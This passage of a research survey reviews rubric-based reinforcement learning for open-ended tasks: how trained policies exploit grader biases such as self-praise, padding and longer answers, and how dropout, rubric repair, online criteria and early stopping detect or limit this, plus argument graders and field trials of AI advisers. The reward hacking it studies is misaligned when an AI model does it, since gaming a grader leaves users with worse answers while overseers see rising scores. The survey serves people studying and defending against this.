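where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real quality, *B* is the grader's bias and ε is noise. In these terms, reward hacking is a rise in *B* while *r*<sub>true</sub> stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe either quantity in an ordinary run, so Wang and colleagues add a bias of their own. One grader gives a normal score, and a second adds 0.5 whenever the answer has a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise for itself.

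Qwen3-4B, trained with each bias on two datasets, exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the HealthBench run that rewarded self-praise, the policy scored 36.1 at the end of training, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without the added bias.

Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and tended to start sooner when the favored feature was already common in good answers. For example, it began at step 116 in the instruction-following data, where the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers, but at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in successful answers. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern. If it holds, the earliest shortcuts will often be the hardest to notice, since they look like part of a good answer.

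Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking using the gap between the biased and normal scores and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the favored feature. Both measures require knowing the bias in advance. For ordinary runs, they propose an AI agent that reads the training log, including prompts, answers and scores, and looks for the point where the model starts using a shortcut. Runs with an added bias can be used to test the agent because the start of hacking in those runs is known.

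This is cheaper than having three leading models grade every criterion, but it is suited to catching different errors. The agent can find self-praise because the same phrase recurs across answers. Most of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues classified involve missing or imprecise content, which can look different in every answer. Their panel can catch those errors without anyone having to guess the shortcut first.

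### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare its answers with the base model's. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

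| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for the rubric-free comparison probably helped the base model. Judges had to count false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which is a reasonable standard for medicine.

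*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine with other models. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 65.7% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. But in science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90.3%. A developer who relies on one rubric-free judge could therefore conclude that training improved the answers or made them worse, depending on the judge.

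Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, such as facts, formatting and disclaimers, and 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing every way it can mislead or ramble. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for content by weight, up from 27.6%, but its score for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

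The evidence for this explanation is correlational. As training went on, answers to the same prompt that met more of the criteria that reward including something also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false showed no such link (−0.01), so the policy may have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. But all these quantities change together during training, and something else could be causing the changes. A direct test would be to train the same policy on rubrics that give more weight to faults and see whether the damage shrinks.

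Mahmoud and colleagues also found that rubric-free quality fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. That weighting can't explain the smaller fall, even though it seems to fit their explanation, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges were never given them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the damage to the weighted sum, since grouping the same criteria undid part of it in medicine. Halving the length limit helped much less, making answers 42% shorter but raising the score on held-out physician criteria by only 1.1 points. A model trained to imitate answers from RubricHub, with no reward, scored 12.2 points higher than the untrained model, so the training data alone didn't cause the damage.

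The two explanations are compatible. Most of the loss remained after grouping, so missing criteria could still account for some of it. The rewritten groups also scored 2.3 points higher with their voiding conditions than without them, and those conditions cover faults that the original criteria left out.

### Stronger graders and earlier stopping

The simplest remedy is a better grader. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader instead of GPT-4o-mini, rubric-free quality fell by about 1 point rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. But even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model it started from. The stronger grader also costs substantially more to run.

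A developer who can't afford a stronger grader can stop training before the damage builds up. Checking with a panel would show when, but Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. Then they measure how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

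$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}\right]$$

Each ℓ is the average log-probability of a token in the answer. If the average is −1.2 with the question alone and −0.9 with the rubric added, Δ is −0.3. A value near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, about when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising. In tests with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's best point left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the highest training reward.

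The gap can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric it was trained on. With the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but the rubric-free judges preferred the base model.

### Dropping criteria at random

Another approach is to make shortcuts less reliable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. It grades all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

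Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has an even chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 2, because it is either 4 or 0, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer whose lead depends on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

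One study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. When training used all the rubric criteria, Claude's HealthBench score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Between steps 400 and 600, Claude's score averaged 28.2% with all the criteria and 30.1% with half of them dropped. On science questions, the corresponding averages were 50.4% and 57.4%.

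Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar, at 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine and 69.8% and 67.5% in science. So dropout is less useful to a developer who can tell when to stop training.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50% and improved results in both fields at every model size. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a medical score of 27.0%.

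### Grouping criteria by decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls its rewritten groups protocol-level rubrics because they follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. On the held-out physician criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 45.8 with these rubrics and 29.5 with a weighted sum, a larger gain than Qwen3-4B's. Qwen3-4B also scored higher with the rubrics on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, at 35.0 compared with 32.1.

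One test question was "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on a weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the policy trained on protocol-level rubrics wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

But the smaller policy got worse as training went on, partly because the reward adds up the groups. In a separate set of runs, its score fell from 50.3 after 50 steps to 35.3 by the end, while the weighted-sum policy's score fell to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. The grouped policy's answers also grew from an average of 3,000 characters before training to 9,800.

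### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for gaps in the rubric before the policy learns to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a bad answer that still earns full marks. If an independent judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. For the charity rubric, the attacker might write an answer that meets every criterion but urges the director to sign a ten-year lease at once.

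Rubrics repaired this way were 77.1% accurate on average at identifying the better of two answers across nine tests, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for those from the method in *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, growing from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark.

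Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. They kept their lead when the scoring adjusted for length and style, which suggests the gains didn't come only from padding. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the study didn't track false credit during training. The repairs take many model calls per rubric, and they can fix only faults that the attacker finds and the judge recognizes.

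### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

Some shortcuts appear only after training starts. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during the run. For each prompt, a model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns the important differences into about eight new criteria. These included rules against listing too much and giving needless detail. The fixed rubrics tended to lack such rules.

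On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares chatbot answers, fixed human-written rubrics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, and adding criteria during training raised it to 55.0%. After adjusting for length, the rates were 28.2% before training, 28.0% with fixed rubrics and 30.4% with added criteria. Most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers, though the added criteria produced a small gain that length doesn't explain.

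*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train a model that searches for sources and writes research reports. At each step, another model reads a group of reports and writes criteria that reward new strengths and penalize new tricks. One trick was to copy retrieved passages word for word, which made the citations look precise. Training without these added criteria lowered average test scores by up to 2 points. Even with them, a higher training reward didn't always mean better test results.

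They keep the criteria whose scores vary most between answers, but *Rubric Dropout* reports a poor result from giving such criteria extra weight. The methods differ in other ways, and new criteria may prevent the policy from settling on one shortcut, but nobody has compared the methods directly.

Fan and Yoon also revise their rubrics and score answers more strictly. The grader gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. An answer that tells the charity director the reserves will last twenty months contains the required content but gets no credit because the figure is wrong. After each stage of training, a model may reword an unclear criterion, but the change stands only if it improves agreement with a reference panel and keeps the original meaning.

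On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, Qwen3-4B scored 8.83 before training, 10.56 after ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, and 13.02 after the full method, which revises the rubric during training. A new policy trained on the finished rubric scored 9.04, lower than with the original rubric, so the benefit seems to come from matching the criteria to the policy's current mistakes. It isn't clear how much revision adds, though, because a variant of GRPO without it scored 13.28 on the same test and each figure comes from a single run.

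A developer can use several of these measurements as warning signs during a run:

| Warning sign | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Training reward rises while a stronger grader's score, using the same rubric, stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting the grader's mistakes |
| Judges prefer the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it | The rubric probably omits or underweights something important |
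| Credit survives when someone deletes the required content | The grader is giving vacuous credit |
| The self-internalization gap stops closing | Further training is unlikely to help with this grader and rubric |
| The win rate rises, but not after adjusting for length | The policy is winning mainly with longer answers |
| The same phrases or headings spread through high-scoring answers to unrelated prompts | The policy has found a feature that the grader favors |

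## Training strategic advice

The most direct way to reward strategic advice would be to score it by its result. An answer that told the charity director to open the second site would score 1 if she opened it and it did well, and 0 if the charity went under. A developer who could score answers this way wouldn't need a rubric or a grader.

### Why results make a poor reward

One obstacle is luck. If the funder happens to renew the grant, an answer that recommended expanding without asking about the grant may look wise. Suppose sound advice succeeds 70% of the time and poor advice 50%. To tell them apart, a developer has to follow this many decisions of each kind:

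$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. Detecting a gap of 20 points, which is large, takes 93 decisions of each kind, or 186 in all. For success rates of 60% and 55%, the number rises to about 1,530 of each kind.

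Rewarding advice by its outcome would give a very noisy signal, even though a training algorithm averages over many prompts and doesn't have to settle any single case. Suppose the policy gives one sound answer and one poor answer to the same question, the developer can somehow see how both turn out, and luck affects each separately. In half of cases, both succeed or both fail, and the policy learns nothing. In 35%, only the sound answer succeeds. In the other 15%, only the poor answer succeeds, and the update pushes the policy toward it.

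As with the bakery owner, the result comes years later and only for the option the director chose, so GRPO has no second result to compare it with. Comparing her with other directors doesn't solve the problem, because charities that choose caution may have been weaker to begin with. A simulated charity would give quick results for every answer, but the policy would learn whatever works in the simulation. Forecasts are easier to score because many resolve within months, but the director could have a good forecast about the grant and still not know what to do.

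Developers therefore need a reward they can calculate as soon as the policy has written its answer. The three main candidates are professional standards, the quality of the arguments, and consistency.

### Rubrics from professionals

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions about law and finance, with 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They based the questions on their own work or on what clients ask them. In about a quarter of the finance questions and nearly half of the legal ones, the person asking isn't an expert, like the charity director.

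Each question has between 10 and 30 criteria, with weights from −10 to 10. Each weight was chosen by first picking one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. The finance criteria cover much of what a client wants from an accountant, including accuracy, showing how the answer reached its figures, disclosing risks, handling uncertainty and practical usefulness. Most readers also had to be likely to judge each criterion the same way, and a jurisdiction was often specified, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. These rules make grading more reliable, but they favor the parts of advice on which professionals already agree.

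When Akyürek and colleagues published their results in November 2025, the best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the questions, they were 0.39 and 0.37, partly because the researchers had picked the questions on which the same 20 models did worst. Newer models consistently scored higher than older ones, so leading models have probably improved since. The models were better at following instructions and being practical than at making correct judgments and showing their working. Some models wrote answers nearly twice as long as the best ones but scored lower.

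GPT-4.1 agreed with two experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Over 101 tasks, its average kappa with the experts was 0.605, and the kappa between the experts was 0.589. The benchmark is therefore usable, but experts applying the same rubric line to the same answer still disagree fairly often.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) goes further into business strategy. Its 80 tasks are divided equally among physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and each calls for a report of several pages that a professional might assign to a junior colleague. The 38 task writers spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and couldn't use language models. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. At ten hours each, experts would need 1.1 million hours to write rubrics for the 110,000 prompts in RubricHub.

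The best model in the study, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, scored 65.9%. By the benchmark's own classification, 62.9% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34.1% concern extracting information and 3.0% concern style. The first figure may overstate how much the benchmark tests reasoning. One task is to write an investment memo on a fund that raises money for vaccines on the bond market, and on whether other causes could copy it. One of its reasoning criteria gives credit for stating that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments, which a memo can do without any reasoning. The grader is also given only the answer and the criterion, without the client's question, so it can't tell whether a true statement is relevant.

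Both projects are benchmarks, so they measure how well models do on professional criteria but not whether training on such criteria produces better advice. Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard did train a model in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), and they present their method as a way to use scarce expert judgment in finance. But their model rewrites users' questions as search queries rather than giving advice, and the questions came from a general-knowledge dataset.

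Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent (35% of the weight), naming the key people and things (25%), being specific (25%) and being well formed (15%). A grader scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the reward combined the weighted score with a mechanical check of whether the search found the answer. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model.

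| Query | Answer found in the top three results |
|---|---|
| User's question, unchanged | 71.9% |
| Policy trained on a pass/fail search reward | 68.0% |
| Policy trained on a graded search reward | 71.9% |
| Policy trained on the graded reward plus the rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The rubric added about two points compared with leaving the question unchanged. Bansal and colleagues report a gain of up to 6%, but that is relative to the pass/fail reward, which did worse than the unchanged question. Two outside models that were not given the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher, at 0.755 on average instead of 0.743.

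The pass/fail reward did poorly largely because it often gave all eight queries in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. Scores differed in only 6.5% of groups, compared with about 44% under the full reward. A reward based on whether a business decision succeeded would also be pass/fail, so it would have this problem as well as the noise. The study is encouraging because it suggests that a rubric may need little expert time. But its reward depended mostly on a mechanical check, and only the arithmetic in the charity director's question can be checked that way.

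### Rating arguments instead of advice

The dataset of rated arguments that contains Aunt Dahlia is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). The version that Cooper and colleagues described in August 2026 has 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. Raters give each argument seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position depends on the point under attack, and strength is how far the attack succeeds. "Dead weight" is the share of the text that adds nothing to the argument, and "single issue" is whether the argument sticks to one point. The other three scores are correctness, clarity and an overall rating.

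To compare a model's ratings with an expert's, Cooper and colleagues add up the differences, ignoring their signs:

$$L = 0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

The rubric multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't tell whether an argument fails against a major point or succeeds against a minor one. If the expert finds an argument very unclear, only the overall and clarity scores count.

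Claude Opus 4's rating of the failed Aunt Dahlia critique illustrates the formula. Opus 4 gave the critique an overall score of 0.9 and Emery Cooper gave it 0, which adds 0.45 to the loss. Opus 4's centrality times strength was also 0.9 against Cooper's 0, adding 0.18, and its correctness score was 1 against 0, adding 0.1. The other scores matched, so the total loss is 0.73. Opus 4's average loss on the 2025 version of the dataset was 0.242.

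Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a grader trained on LMCA learns mostly to predict one person's ratings. Cooper and colleagues tested how much this matters on the earlier version. On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld had also rated, his ratings were closer to Cooper's (a loss of 0.139) than were those of GPT-5, then the best model (0.208).

They also had four to six people rate the same 52 critiques and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. The raters' average losses against the group's final average were between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from the final average. When she rechecked them before the discussion, with models' ratings to hand, the difference fell to 0.077. One careful person's first ratings therefore contain a fair amount of error,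 much of which can be removed by rechecking them.

The discussion supports the idea that people can agree about arguments while disagreeing about conclusions. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. The three large disagreements that remained were about what a text meant, how compelling an intuition was, and whether the position had already allowed for the objection. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. Their raters were a small group with shared interests in philosophy and AI safety, and a panel of charity trustees might not share their intuitions about risk.

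A grader could also score well on this dataset by recognizing who wrote a critique rather than judging its quality. Most of the model-written critiques are weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong.

### Consistency and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

Checking consistency doesn't require an expert. In ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a model gives probabilities or preferences in separate conversations. If the model gives a 60% chance that the funder will renew the grant, it can't consistently give a 70% chance that both the funder will renew it and the second site will break even. The dataset has nearly 14,000 model-written constraints of 18 types. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567 of them, and only those count toward the index.

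A consistency test can show that an adviser is hard to trust, but an adviser could pass it and still be wrong about every probability. Consistency would also be easy to game as a reward. A policy that answered 50% to both questions about the charity would satisfy the constraint, since the two figures only have to be in the right order or equal. A developer would have to combine consistency with a reward for informative answers.

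Opus 5 leads the index with a score of 73.6 and a margin of error of 2.1, clearly below the estimated ceiling of 91. The ceiling is below 100 because of the LMCA score, which counts for 60% of the index. According to Epoch AI, this score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, and a perfect judge would score only about 85. If that judge also scored 100 on ACCoRD and the decision-theory questions, its total would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

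The three tests measure how well a model judges arguments, keeps its beliefs consistent and answers set questions. None requires the model to write an argument, let alone a recommendation. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a writing test and already have a method for it. One model writes a new argument against a position, and another rates it using the rubric, with expert-rated arguments against the same position as examples. They describe the ratings as fairly accurate. A developer could use such ratings as a reward in training.

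### A grader trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a grader that needs less compute, which its developers built partly as a step toward such a reward. They started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. They ask it for a single digit from 0 to 9 and average the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the rating is 7.4. This is faster than asking the model to reason at length and averaging several ratings, which would vary from one attempt to the next. The same text always gets the same rating, and two answers will rarely tie.

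The researchers then trained the model on the expert ratings. For each critique, the target is a bell curve over the ten digits, centered on the expert's rating. This penalizes a near miss less than a bad one and keeps the model from producing a middling average by splitting its probability between two extremes. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data into training and test sets, making three passes through the training data each time.

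The main measure is the grader's average error on pairs of critiques of the same position. If the grader ranks a pair as the expert did, the error is 0. If it reverses them, the error is the gap between the expert's two ratings, so reversing an excellent critique and a worthless one adds far more error than reversing two similar ones. If it ties them, the error is half the gap. Before training, Qwen's average error was 0.108 with the single-digit method, only slightly higher than the 0.100 with written reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.065 and 0.050.

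Training reduced the grader's error in all five divisions and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. The trained grader often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement was on worthless critiques, which the experts had rated 0.1 or lower. One test set included 58 worthless critiques written by models. The untrained grader gave these an average score of 0.72 and scored 29% of them 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high. For 42 worthless critiques written by people, the share scored 0.9 or higher fell from 10% to 0%.

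The fall from 29% to 0% is a large improvement in a failure that would ruin a reward. But it comes from a single test set, and a worthless critique that now scores 0.8 would still count as fixed. The untrained grader's 29% may also be unusually high, because the dataset's creators deliberately included critiques that misled other model graders. If *Chasing the Tail* is right that accuracy among the best answers matters most in training, the improvement is mostly at the less important end of the scale.

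The developers also checked whether the grader had merely learned to mark down machine prose. The trained grader kept its advantage when they had the test critiques reworded, which rules out simple memorization of wording. But the untrained grader's ratings also hardly changed, even though it was giving high marks to worthless critiques. A grader can therefore rate reworded critiques consistently and still respond to the wrong thing, such as the structure of a confident objection, which rewording preserves.

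Translation into Mandarin gave a less clear result. In two of the five divisions, the trained grader did worse on the translations than the untrained one. The developers suspected that they had stopped training too early, so they tried a longer run on one division:

| Test critiques | Error before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
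| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

After twelve passes, the grader was almost as accurate in Mandarin as in English, although it had trained on 262 critiques instead of 343. This is better evidence than the paraphrases provide that its scores depend on content, because translation removes most of the English style. But the result comes from one run, and one person supplied nearly all the ratings in both the training and test sets.

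The developers had not trained a policy against the grader when they published it. They called that a natural next step and expected reward hacking to be a major challenge. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also uses LMCA, but only to test how well its models rate arguments. It remains an open question whether a policy trained against such a grader would learn to argue better or just learn to get higher scores.

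For the charity director, a developer could use her expansion plan as the position text and reward the policy for raising the strongest objection to it. An objection that the lease would outlast the money should score well for centrality and strength. This would teach the policy to find the weak point in a plan, which is a large part of strategic advice, but not to judge when a plan is good enough to go ahead despite its weak points.

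### AI advice in the field

None of these rewards measures whether people who take the advice end up better off. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the best evidence on that, from a 2023 experiment with small businesses in Kenya. A random half of the 640 owners got access to a WhatsApp adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions and explained their benefits and how to carry them out. The other owners got a business training guide, which almost nobody used.

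To reduce noise in the results, the researchers surveyed the owners three times before the experiment and four times after it, and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. Even so, they couldn't tell whether the average effect was positive or negative. The estimate was 0.05 or −0.01 standard deviations, depending on how they treated extreme values, and in both cases the margin of error included zero.

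The adviser's effect depended on how well a business had already been doing, a difference that the average did not show and that the researchers had planned in advance to look for. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in the version published in *Management Science*, reports that businesses that had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

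The researchers found no difference between the groups in the questions they asked or the advice they received, but the groups used the advice differently. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that struggling owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and buying advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough new business. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their businesses. One car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café rented out gaming accessories. This part of the analysis was exploratory. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may give fewer generic suggestions.

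A grader that read only the advice in this experiment would have given about the same marks to what each group of owners received, yet one group gained and the other lost. A rubric that rewards coverage might even favor a list of five suggestions over one good one. A rubric could instead take points off for recommending a price cut without asking about margins, or give credit for saying which suggestion to try first and when to drop it. The researchers propose giving the adviser more information about each business and adding warnings about tactics that destroy margins. But the experiment doesn't show whether any of these changes would help, because every owner had the same adviser.

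Outside business, people also seem willing to act on a model's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The trial found no significant long-term benefit to their well-being compared with casual conversation. If users follow advice this readily, developers can't count on them to notice when a policy has learned to sound wise without giving good advice.

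In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), AI advice reduced bias in some cases, depending on the bias and on how the advice was presented. The study gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States four scenarios, each designed to trigger a known bias. These biases included the sunk cost effect, in which people stick with a failing plan because they have already invested in it, and outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out. The scenarios were invented and each had a known error to avoid, so they resemble exam questions more than real business decisions.

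More field evidence is coming. Cirera (2026, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*) plans a final survey of sales and profits in 2027. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of a language model as a substitute mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. A trial with self-employed people in Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), is due to end in December 2026. To test rubric training directly, researchers would have to give some owners the model from before training and others the model from after it. They could learn something within weeks, before profit data were available, by recording which suggestions the struggling owners chose.

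## Training moral reasoning and ethical advice

The woman in the dementia case must choose between answering her father's repeated questions and keeping his diagnosis from him, as her brother wants. No later result could show which she should do. A developer who rewarded one verdict would mostly train the policy to share the developer's opinion.

A grader can still check how an answer reaches its advice. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) splits moral reasoning into four abilities. An adviser has to identify the facts that matter, such as the father's repeated questions and the short time he may have left to make his own plans. It has to see what those facts mean morally, namely that the father has a claim to decide about his own care and his son has a reason to spare him distress. It has to weigh these considerations and explain why one counts for more here. Finally,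 its recommendation has to follow from that weighing and be something the woman can act on, such as "Ask him how much he wants to know, and tell him that much" rather than "Consider everyone's feelings."

Many tests do the first part of this work for the model by highlighting the moral features of a ready-made scenario. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that researchers rely too much on such scenarios and on predicting verdicts, and too rarely test whether a model recognizes that it needs more information. In a real request, the woman might mention in passing that her father has just renewed his car insurance, and forget to say whether he ever told the family what he would want. A good adviser would notice that the car insurance matters and ask about his wishes.

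### Rubrics for a thousand dilemmas

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds with doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In 59% of the dilemmas a person needs advice, and in the rest an AI system has to act on its own. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, each weighted from −3 to 3. A second expert revised each rubric before the researchers reviewed it.

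In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has minutes to decide whether to go for the summit. Maya, a physiologist, needs data from the top that could help treat hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. Alex, the team's most reliable climber and Maya's close friend, has mild confusion and slow reactions, both early signs of altitude sickness. Maya insists she can monitor Alex.

The rubric has 20 criteria. It gives 3 points for explaining that turning back could delay a treatment that would save lives, 3 for seeing that Alex's symptoms may signal danger for the others, and 2 for noting the threat to grant funding. Stating any clear conclusion earns 3 points, and explaining how the reasoning supports it earns another 3. An answer loses 3 points if it recommends that the team leave Alex behind with Maya, and another 3 if it claims that one option is universally correct. As in the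 charity example, an answer gets credit for avoiding the negative criteria, so a blank answer would earn 6 of the 51 possible points.

The rubric has no criterion that rewards two good points: Maya's professional stake in the data makes her a doubtful judge of whether Alex can go on, and the scenario doesn't include what Alex wants. But an answer can earn 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, which isn't stated in the scenario.

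Chiu and colleagues tested whether the rubrics favor one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong answers of about 500 words, and other experts wrote strong answers for the opposite conclusion. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference, which is decent evidence that the rubrics don't reward a particular verdict. Good philosophers also fell well short of full marks, either because 500 words is too short or because the criteria include points that a good answer can leave out.

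Two experts who graded the same answers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.75. The researchers then used GPT-oss-120b as the grader because it was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 and cost $1.91 instead of $156 on the validation set. The table shows how 14 models from 2025 performed.

| Dimension | Share of criteria | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
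| Logical process: how the considerations combine | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome: options and what they involve | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Clear process: systematic, supported reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Harmless outcome: no illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

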